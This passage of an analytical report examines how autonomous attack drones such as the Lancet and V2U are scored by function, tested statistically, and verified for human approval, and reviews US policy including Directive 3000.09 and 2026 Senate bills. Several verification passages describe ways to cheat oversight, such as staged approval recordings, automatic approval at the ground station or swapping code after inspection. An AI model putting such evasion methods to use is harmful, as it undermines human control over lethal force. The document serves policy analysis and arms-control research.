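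The objection is convincing when a whole machine is given one level, but weaker when each function has its own. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, an earlier American study, defined separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. eVTOL News goes further and treats "autonomous" as a yes-or-no property of each task. That works well for approval, since a weapon either waits for a person or doesn't, but less well for detection, where an operator and a program often search the same picture together.

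The board also wrote that no fully autonomous systems exist, on the grounds that people supervise every system to some degree. This is true if giving a machine its orders counts as supervision, but not if supervision means being able to intervene, because nobody could have intervened in the flight of a V2U that had no modem.

### Five drones scored by function

The table below scores each function 0 if a person does it, 1 if a person does it with software's help or only some of the time, and 2 if no person takes part after launch. *Navigation* includes the final approach, and *abort* means stopping the attack before impact or weapon release. An entry is *observed* if wreckage, footage or accounts of combat use support it, *claimed* if officials, makers or analysts have stated or inferred it but the matter is not settled, and *unknown* if there is too little information to score it. The V2U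 has two rows because its equipment changed.

| | Navigation | Detection | Selection | Approval | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okhotnik | 2, claimed | 2, claimed | 2, claimed | 0, claimed | unknown |
| Altius | 2, claimed | 0 or 2, claimed | 0 or 2, claimed | unknown | unknown |
| Lancet | 1, observed | 1, claimed | 0, observed | 0, observed | 1, claimed |
| Standard Molniya | 1, observed | 0, observed | 0, observed | 0, observed | 1, claimed |
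| V2U with modem | 1, claimed | 2, claimed | 1, claimed | 1, claimed | 1, claimed |
| V2U without modem | 2, observed | 2, claimed | 2, claimed | 2, observed | 2, observed |

The scores for the two heavy drones are based on what people have said about them, including plans for future versions. The Okhotnik's row combines a 2020 source, who said the drone would search for targets by itself, with the 2021 account that a Su-57 pilot would have the final say. The Altius has two scores in some columns because Izvestia's report gave two versions of how the drone would attack.

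None of the five drones is marked as observed selecting targets by software, because even the later V2U's lack of a modem shows only that nobody could approve or stop the attack, not that software chose the target.

A high navigation score does not show whether a drone selects its own targets. The Okhotnik and the later V2U both score 2 for navigation, but the Okhotnik's pilot is supposed to approve each attack, while the V2U's crew has no way to do so. A Shahed sent to fixed coordinates would also score 2 for navigation, but 0 for target selection because people chose the coordinates before launch.

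The overall level of one drone can vary widely with the scale. Another ten-level scale, which Chakour (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, reproduces in a review for a US defence information centre, asks whether a human or a robot does the sensing, planning and acting. The levels below are rough placements for a V2U without a modem, on the assumption that its software does select the target:

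| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 or above | Nobody can approve or veto the attack |
| Air Force control levels, judged by route | 1 | It can fly a mission planned in advance |
| Air Force control levels, judged by targeting | 8 | It chooses targets of opportunity |
| ALFUS mission complexity | About 4, or 7 in a group | One vehicle has a simple task; a team that makes joint decisions has a harder one |
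| ALFUS human independence | About 10 | Nobody interacts with it after launch |
| Sense, plan and act | 8 or 10 | People may have set a general goal before launch |

The Air Force scale and Sheridan and Verplank's scale can even rank two drones in opposite orders. If the Okhotnik coordinates its flight with a Su-57, as Russia intends, it would reach level 5 on the Air Force scale and rank above a single V2U judged by its route. An Okhotnik that waits for its pilot's approval is also at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it ranks below the V2U there.

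At level 8 of the sense, plan and act scale, a person gives the robot a general goal and the robot does the rest. At level 9, a person watches continuously and can override it. The scale therefore ranks a drone under constant supervision as more autonomous than one that has a goal and may have nobody watching. That order may make sense for a warehouse robot, because the person at level 9 does less of the planning, but for a weapon the ability to override matters more.

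### Proposals from 2026 to redefine the categories

All these scales rate a machine, but the software that selects a target may run elsewhere. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The paper recommends that the Pentagon adopt this definition in the update to Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June 2026.

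A program on a server might find an air-defence launcher in reconnaissance video and send the coordinates to a drone, which flies there and dives on it. The drone only follows an instruction, but if nobody has checked the target, the drone and the server have together done what the directive calls selecting and engaging. The directive's current wording may already cover this, since a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected. CSIS mainly objects that people still apply the definition to the drone alone, and its version would remove the doubt.

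The proposal's scope is too broad, because CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could include a program that plans a route around enemy radars but has no part in choosing the target. The narrower test of whether a system selects and engages targets is easier to apply.

CSIS also uses two standards for the V2U. It calls the drone "fully autonomous" but says nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", in which a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. The V2U could fall short of that second standard and still select and engage targets by itself, which is all CSIS's proposed definition requires.

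Just Security recommends the smaller change of keeping the Pentagon's categories and clarifying the doubtful cases, such as how closely a "specific target group" must stay together. It also recommends that the Pentagon classify "agentic warfare," a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. Like CSIS, it says autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any one weapon.

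Its example of an existing borderline case is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the quadcopters could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision and adjust their flight after losing the signal. Scoring autonomy by function would give selection a 1 and approval a 0, which describes the attack better than either "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous".

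The two proposals differ most over weapons that can attack on their own but whose users still require human approval. Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, while CSIS's definition depends on what the system can do. If the Hornet can attack without its operator, as an Azov officer said, it would be an autonomous weapon under CSIS's definition even if Azov's crews approved every strike. Under Just Security's approach, it would be semi-autonomous as long as the unit kept to that policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does by examining the drone.

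## Testing a drone before use and checking claims of human control

Most of the scores for those five drones rest on what officials, makers or analysts have said. An army that owns a drone can check such claims by flying it many times and counting the mistakes. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a person approves each attack, because a drone that requires approval may differ from another of the same type that doesn't by only a few lines of code.

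### From simulation to service

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for air-defence launchers and attacks them by itself. Testing can start in simulation before anyone has built the aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for American government test teams, describes simulations that run faster than real time and can test the software in trillions of scenarios. Testers can also simulate events that would be dangerous to stage, such as a bus stopping beside the launcher during the final dive. But a detector that recognises simulated launchers may still fail to recognise real ones that are muddy and parked under trees.

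The testers then run the software on the computer that will fly in the drone. This can reveal new errors, because developers may have to compress a detector to fit a small computer, which may change its behavior. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, tells testers to account for this.

Flights on a range add wind, vibration and a real camera. The testers know where every launcher, lorry and tractor stands, so they can count missed targets as well as false alarms. In the operational trials that follow, ordinary crews use the drone against people playing the enemy, who can jam the link, move their vehicles and put out decoys. The manual also calls for attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its training data.

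Once the drone is in service, the manual requires testers to watch for *data drift*, a growing difference between what the camera sees and what the developers trained the software on. Testers must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. All of this requires data back from the drone, so testers get the least evidence of mistakes from drones with the least human control, such as a V2U without a modem.

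### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under its directive, the Department of Defense requires realistic trials of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from its operator. A drone with no link to its operator can only break off, so testers would want to check that it doesn't attack a launcher it finds just outside its area.

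Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The first review covers the design and test plans. By the second, the programme must have demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

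Weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from these reviews, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover a great deal, since a supply robot in enemy territory could carry an autonomous gun for its own protection and use it on a tank formation it happened to meet. A loitering munition sent to hunt launchers would not qualify for any exemption. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

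The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and says programmes should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission. A weapon could therefore pass with an error rate the public never learns.

Outsiders can't tell how often the senior reviews happen either. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo one. That might mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that officials had granted waivers. Field experiments don't need a review, because the directive doesn't cover early science and technology work. By September 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on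 lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers. A legislative text, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notice of them. Such notices would help lawmakers count the waivers, but not the weapons that officials had judged exempt from the start. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that the hurried revision ordered in June could leave less time for testing.

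### How many trials are enough

Even if the launcher-hunting drone completes 300 trials without attacking anything it shouldn't, it could still make mistakes. A drone that attacks the wrong object once in every 500 trials on average would get through 300 without an error more than half the time.

Let *p* be the chance of a wrong engagement in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

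*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 trials, *p* is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty, which is what testers mean when they say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials. The documentation for the engineering software package *reliability* gives the exact number as 2,995.

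A single mistake makes the task much longer:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no wrong engagement | Trials needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how many drones an army launches. If a drone used as heavily as the Molniya-2, at about 2,200 launches a month, hit the wrong object in 1 per cent of launches, that would be about 22 wrong objects a month. At 0.1 per cent, it would be about two.

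Three thousand live trials of a munition that costs as much as the Lancet would destroy $150 million worth of drones. Testers can save most of the drones by making them break off the dive shortly before impact. But then they learn nothing about the last seconds, when a tracker may still switch to another vehicle.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If testers show the detector 3,000 separate objects that are not targets and get no false alarms, they can conclude that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.1 per cent per object. In the earlier example, the drone passed 995 such objects while searching an area. At 0.1 per cent each, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm per flight. If it attacked everything it marked, keeping wrong attacks below 1 per cent of flights would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 per cent per object. Proving that rate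 would take about 300,000 objects with no false alarms.

A drone can also get through testing without a mistaken attack because it hardly ever attacks, or because the range has nothing on it to attack by mistake. The number of trials means little unless the testers also report how many real targets the drone hit and how many tractors, buses and ambulances it passed without attacking.

RAND, an American research organisation, asked the same question about self-driving cars: how many miles would they have to drive without failure to show that they were safe enough? Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who also write about self-driving cars, cite earlier work showing that some systems need to be so reliable that it would be infeasible to test them enough. Testers can add other evidence, such as simulation and code analysis, but Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question how to combine this with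 trial results in a statistically sound way. If an army reports one reliability figure based partly on simulation, that figure therefore depends partly on somebody's judgement of how realistic the simulation was.

### Familiar scenes and retrained software

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of error is the same in each. Tests on a range can easily break both assumptions. If 300 flights cover only 30 different scenes, and the software always reacts to the same scene in the same way, the testers have only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the chance of error is then 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

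Using 300 different drones would not help, because they all carry the same detector. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time. If the software mistakes a tractor for a launcher, every drone that sees the tractor from the same angle will probably make the same mistake, whereas a second human pilot may not repeat the first one's error.

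Testing on scenes that resemble the training data also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object in 0.1 per cent of flights over open fields and 5 per cent of flights over towns. Tests over fields alone would give an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If 30 per cent of its flights in use are over towns and the rest are over fields, the real rate is 1.57 per cent, almost 16 times as high. Testers can't cover every condition. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, background objects and enemy actions could combine in billions to trillions of ways.

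One remedy, required by the 2024 manual, is to test the detector on an independent set of pictures that its developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. If developers could see the set, they might adjust the detector until it passed, and the score would then mainly show how well it handled those pictures.

Testers can also run difficult scenes more often than they occur in war. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies industrial safety, explains how to correct for this by weighting each result. If town centres make up 2 per cent of expected missions but half of the trials, each result there gets a weight of one twenty-fifth in the overall error rate. This method can save many test flights, but testers have to know which scenes are dangerous and how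 common they are, so it does not help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

Retraining creates a further problem, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. The manual notes that training can produce different models even from the same data, so a small addition to the training pictures could cause a large change in behaviour. The directive requires tests after every change to check that critical safety features still work. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Adding striped lorries to the training pictures could shift the scores of every other vehicle, yet it might not seem substantial enough to require that review.

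An army that retrained its detector every month would need to run about 100 trials a day to repeat 3,000 trials for each version. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the AI rapidly, which sharpens the conflict between frequent updates and thorough testing. The practical compromise is to check each new version automatically on stored pictures and then fly fewer live trials, though these may miss a rare fault that appears only in flight.

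### Russian testing

Much less is public about how Russia tests its drones. Russia has not published error rates for any software that selects targets. According to Bondar, the state usually pays for mass production only after a design has succeeded in battle, as the Molniya did. Private drone schools also let operators try new systems extensively during training and report problems to the engineers.

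Testing a drone in combat exposes it to real jamming, weather and an opponent trying to win, which are hard to reproduce on a range. But combat is a poor way to measure how often a drone attacks the wrong object, because nobody knows in advance which objects are targets, and a drone with no link sends back no record of what it hit. It also makes people nearby test subjects against their will. Bondar writes that Russia has kept developing the V2U through combat use despite civilian casualties.

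She describes Russia's general approach to AI regulation as deliberately soft, with rules introduced in phases and certification for "trusted" technologies. A 2026 draft AI law reportedly exempts defence. If so, the law would not require anyone to test a weapon even if it passed. The armed forces may have secret internal testing rules.

### Why inspecting a drone does not settle who approves

Even a thoroughly tested drone may attack with or without a person's approval. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that a weapon which finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a "go" signal could become fully autonomous through a simple software change. The Mini Harpy's maker already sells it with both a human-approval mode and a fully autonomous mode.

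Arms inspectors usually look for things they can count or measure. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts autonomy with uranium enrichment, which needs large, recognisable sets of centrifuges. A ban on all armed drones would also be fairly easy to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But about 40 countries already have armed drones (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), and they are unlikely to give them up.

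Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* argues that methods for explaining how neural networks work are not yet good enough to give conclusive evidence. This seriously limits how well inspectors could predict which object a detector will choose. It matters less for the approval step, which can be ordinary code that a competent programmer could find and check to see whether it waits for a signal.

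The greater difficulty is that, as Altmann notes, a state could load a different version of the code soon after the inspectors left. Armed forces would also resist showing their code to foreigners, who might learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. Even if the code waits for an approval signal, inspectors cannot tell from it whether a person sends that signal. A program at the ground station could approve every target automatically, and the drone would behave the same way.

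### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Under their scheme, a treaty would require a person to select each target and start each attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. The states would set up an organisation to check compliance. For each attack:

1. The control station records the video on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
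2. A device that they call a "glass box", because its design is open to everyone, computes a *hash* of this record and notes the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. A second glass box on the drone notes when the weapon fires and stores the control station's code, which arrives over the radio link.
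4. Inspectors periodically collect the codes, while the state keeps the recordings.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the recording and computes the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

The time recorded at the control station must be earlier than the time recorded on the drone, since otherwise the operator's command could not have caused the shot. Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation could choose attacks to check at random and might wait some months before asking for the recordings, so that they no longer reveal anything useful to the enemy.

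The scheme handles changing software well because it checks what happened in an attack, not what the drone could do. It might also show how carefully people approve targets. A recording in which the operator accepts a target 0.4 seconds after it appears would be evidence that the operator had not studied the picture. Gubrud and Altmann would also require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition. The coloured boxes in the Azov footage would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

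But a matching hash shows only that a recording is unchanged, and a crew could have staged it by filming an operator pressing a button that was not connected to anything. The identification codes show who owns the key, but the owner may have lent it to a colleague. An attack by a drone without a glass box leaves no code, so the organisation would have to learn of the attack from other evidence and work out whose drone it was. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

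Loitering munitions are harder to check because the glass box on board is destroyed in the attack. Altmann suggests that the munition send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that a glass box there compute both codes. All the evidence would then come from equipment held by the state under suspicion. Jamming can also cut the link before the munition has sent its data. With terminal lock-on, the record might end when the operator approved a lorry, and would not show whether the drone hit that lorry or a bus.

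Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. This is convincing for an aircraft such as the Okhotnik, but less so for drones as cheap as the early Molniya. A secure recorder could add noticeably to their price, and inspectors would have to keep track of thousands of control stations.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a later summary by Gubrud and Altmann, combines records with routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to threaten a country's security. In 2013 they argued that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia Molniya weaken that argument for small drones, whose developers can buy the computer, adapt a free detector and test the result in a war already under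 way.

### Inspection after an incident

Kallenborn's alternative does not need the suspected state's cooperation. Investigators would examine drones that had crashed or failed to explode and study how drones behaved in battle. A reaction too fast for a human operator would be suspicious, as would hundreds of drones adapting to events at once. Intelligence services might also supply intercepted orders.

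Each clue is also consistent with human control. Kallenborn himself notes that drones can fly in large numbers along routes that people programmed in advance, and a fast reaction may come from software that only steers the drone. Wreckage can show that no operator was involved, but not that an operator approved the attack. Kallenborn also suggests that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This test works for drones that recognise vehicles by camera, but it would wrongly classify the Harpy as non-autonomous.

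Investigators also need to obtain the drone. They will mostly recover drones that failed, and the side that was attacked usually recovers them, so outsiders may distrust the findings. Kallenborn expects advanced military drones to use encryption or self-destruct. His method is therefore most likely to work on cheap drones and those made by careless developers.

### Locks built into the hardware

A newer idea is to put the check inside the chip that runs the AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* discusses tamper-resistant devices that could confirm or enforce compliance with rules on how AI chips are used. The paper is mainly about data centres but considers extending the devices to weapons. If a device in a weapon only reported on the chip, it would be of limited use, because a state could switch off the reporting at any moment and break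 its promise. A device that enforces a rule could, for example, block an attack unless it received an approval signed with a particular operator's key.

Such a lock would answer the objection that software can change after an inspection, as long as the lock held and the drone had no second computer that could bypass it. It would not stop a state from building other drones with ordinary chips. The Jetson Orin boards in Russian drones are commercial products that Russia obtains despite sanctions, so many unlocked chips would remain in circulation even if new ones had locks. The lock also could not show whether the person holding the key had looked at the target. The paper leaves open whether arms-control commitments can be turned into rules that a device can check. Commanders may also object that the lock could fail in battle and stop the weapon from firing.

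Altmann considers political will a bigger obstacle than technology. Uppsala University (2026) reports that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Small drones meet these conditions poorly, because one autonomous munition threatens a country far less than a hidden nuclear missile does, and the other side can already get some information from captured wreckage.

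States could start without a treaty by depositing the hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary, as Altmann suggests. The intermediary could later confirm that a published recording was genuine. If Ukraine did this for the Hornet, outsiders would have some way to test the Azov officer's statement that the final decision belongs exclusively to the operator. The intermediary would need a hash for every launch, including those where the link failed, because otherwise the army could deposit only the records that showed an operator approving the target.

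## What governments and the United Nations require

Sealed records could show whether an operator approved a strike, but an army that skips approval breaks a rule only if one requires approval. The United States, Russia and Ukraine all say that people remain in control of their weapons. Of the three, only Ukraine describes a person deciding on each target, and its defence ministry did so in a public account of its weapons, not in a published order.

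| Text or position | Date and status | Words on the human role | Must a person approve each target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2023, latest public version | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026, orders an update of the directive | AI systems must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" | No |
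| US Senate committee's defence bill | June 2026, draft | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | No |
| Russian government | Political position | Losing meaningful human control is inadmissible | Not stated |
| Ukrainian defence ministry | August 2026, public statement | An operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets | Yes, as described |
| UN talks in Geneva | November 2026, decision to develop rules | No agreed text | Undecided |

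### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, its purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Possible causes of these failures included human error, faulty code, poor communications and enemy cyber attacks. Final human approval is one way to prevent an unintended attack, but Carter also allowed the armed forces to rely on testing and senior review.

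Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Biden, signed the revision on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, attributed the revision to advances in technology, changes in the department's organisation and a changed security environment. The core of the policy stayed the same. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, had told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach was sound. Human Rights Watch called the new text an inadequate response to the risks and agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

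The definition of an autonomous weapon changed slightly between the two versions. The 2012 text described a weapon that needed no further intervention "by a human operator", while the 2023 text has only "an operator". The Congressional Research Service still gives the definition with the word "human". The deletion probably makes no practical difference, since the directive requires human judgment elsewhere. But where a program on a server picks a target and sends it to a drone, keeping the word would have ruled out the argument that the program was the operator.

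The 2023 version also set up a working group to support the senior reviews and required weapons with AI to follow the department's ethical principles. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the reviews they had to pass. Later that year Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop.

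### Why "appropriate" judgment is not approval

In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained the directive's central requirement for "appropriate" human judgment. The term is flexible because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment means involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

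Suppose a commander learns that air-defence launchers are hidden in a forest, checks that no civilians remain there, and sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds in the next half hour. The commander has decided where, when and against what to use force, but nobody looks at a particular launcher before the drone hits it. This attack could satisfy the directive if the drone had passed its reviews, but a rule requiring final human approval would forbid it.

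An unnamed Defense Department official gave a different impression in June 2026. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes the official as saying that the armed forces ensure that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

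The directive contains no such requirement. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had stated that the duty to exercise human judgment does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop. The official may have counted the decision to launch as a "critical operational decision", in which case the commander in the forest example would be in the loop. But "in the loop" usually means that a person approves the particular target, and in that sense the official's statement is wrong about the directive. It is also hard to reconcile with American practice, because the Patriot's auto-fire mode has let the system fire while its crew only supervised.

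The statement might still describe how the armed forces intend to use their newer drones. But the official named no order that makes this intention binding, and a commander can change it more easily than the department can change a directive.

### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

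The memorandum contains nothing about who approves a strike. The president accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but does not specify what oversight American weapons need. AI systems must be controllable, which by the memorandum's definition means that people can watch a system's workings and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to supervision than to approval. On a loose reading, a drone with no radio could qualify if its users studied the results of each mission and corrected the software before the next one.

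No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Just Security was still discussing what the update should contain on 24 July. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publicising it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The 2023 version is the latest public text, and outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed.

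Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum with six questions, asking for answers by 26 June. Gallego was mainly concerned about attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries. If an autonomous weapon killed people in a country that hosts American forces, its government might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy could therefore gain by deceiving the weapon into making such a mistake. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

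Gallego also asked what would limit the risk if the new text reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. He was defending the existing standard and did not ask the Pentagon to require a person to approve each target. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not received a reply.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the same outlet that any policy in this field could be outdated within six months. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried about the revision than Gallego was, because he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by passing a law that put people at the centre of decisions to use force.

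### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee tried to make these phrases more concrete by listing features that a weapon must have:

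- It allows human operators to supervise it.
- It gives them a way to intervene or end an attack.
- It has a fail-safe that enables manual control.
- It sends its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

A weapon with all these features could still attack without human approval unless somebody stopped it. The draft would push weapons towards human supervision and away from designs that nobody can stop, but it would not require approval. The committee's only absolute rule bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it largely endorsed autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

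After a mistaken strike, investigators could use the records to see which object the software chose and how it scored the alternatives, provided the data reached the ground before a loitering munition destroyed itself. But the Pentagon would hold the records, so foreign governments and the public would not have the independent check that sealed records could provide.

The bill would put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them. The department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed both, the office might have to approve weapons on much less evidence than the bill's sponsors expect.

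Most of the committee's wording comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", but qualifies this with "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone with no radio could argue that supervision isn't appropriate to its design.

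Under a stricter reading, such a drone could never comply, because nobody can intervene once it is in the air. The bill's procedure supports the looser reading. It provides for certifying weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", which would make little sense if none could pass. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the qualification or naming the weapons it covers.

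Kelly's bill would also require a fail-safe that enables manual control when an enemy jams the weapon. This requirement, too, applies only "when appropriate given system design". If jamming cuts the drone's only link to its operator, the operator can't take control. The designer could add a second link that is harder to jam, or program the drone to abandon its attack, which would prevent an unsupervised strike but wouldn't give the operator manual control.

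Kelly's provisions on testing are firmer. The head of the testing office would have to certify any weapon that can attack without supervision before it could enter service. Before that, a separate team would try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and testers would have to examine it again after any significant software update. These requirements would depend on what the weapon can do, so a drone with the Hornet's reported abilities would need certification even if every military unit using it promised to approve each strike.

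The Pentagon would also have to record incidents in a central database, including cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intentions but did not attack it. These near misses are useful because wrong attacks may be too rare to measure directly, and counting only attacks would leave out the software errors that operators caught. If software chose the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of missions and operators caught nine of every ten mistakes, 1,000 missions would produce about one wrong attack and nine near misses.

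The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed defence bill on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive, considering many of the same issues, but leave more of the decisions to the department. The subcommittee on cyber and information technology wanted the rules to also cover AI used for planning, developing targets and recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers had a recent reason to look beyond the weapon itself. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data reportedly listed as a military facility.

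Neither committee's text was law in the summer. In June the Senate bill had yet to reach the floor, and Liang described its path to final passage as uncertain. Both chambers have to pass the same wording, and it is unclear whether the Senate committee's provisions have survived since then. Congress has already passed some reporting duties, though these do not restrict what the Pentagon may approve. The Pentagon must send the defence committees a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029 and, under a newer law, notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

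### Targeting doctrine and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also revised its internal doctrine on choosing targets, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary describes a larger future role for AI in the process, which could mean software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets for staff to approve, long before anyone launches a drone. The headline goes further, claiming that the Pentagon "will entrust" the choice of targets to AI. Life.ru receives funding from a Russian ministry, which is a reason to give its headline less weight than the details Bloomberg found in the documents. A larger role for AI in drawing up target lists would still affect final approval, since the people approving strikes would see more targets chosen by software.

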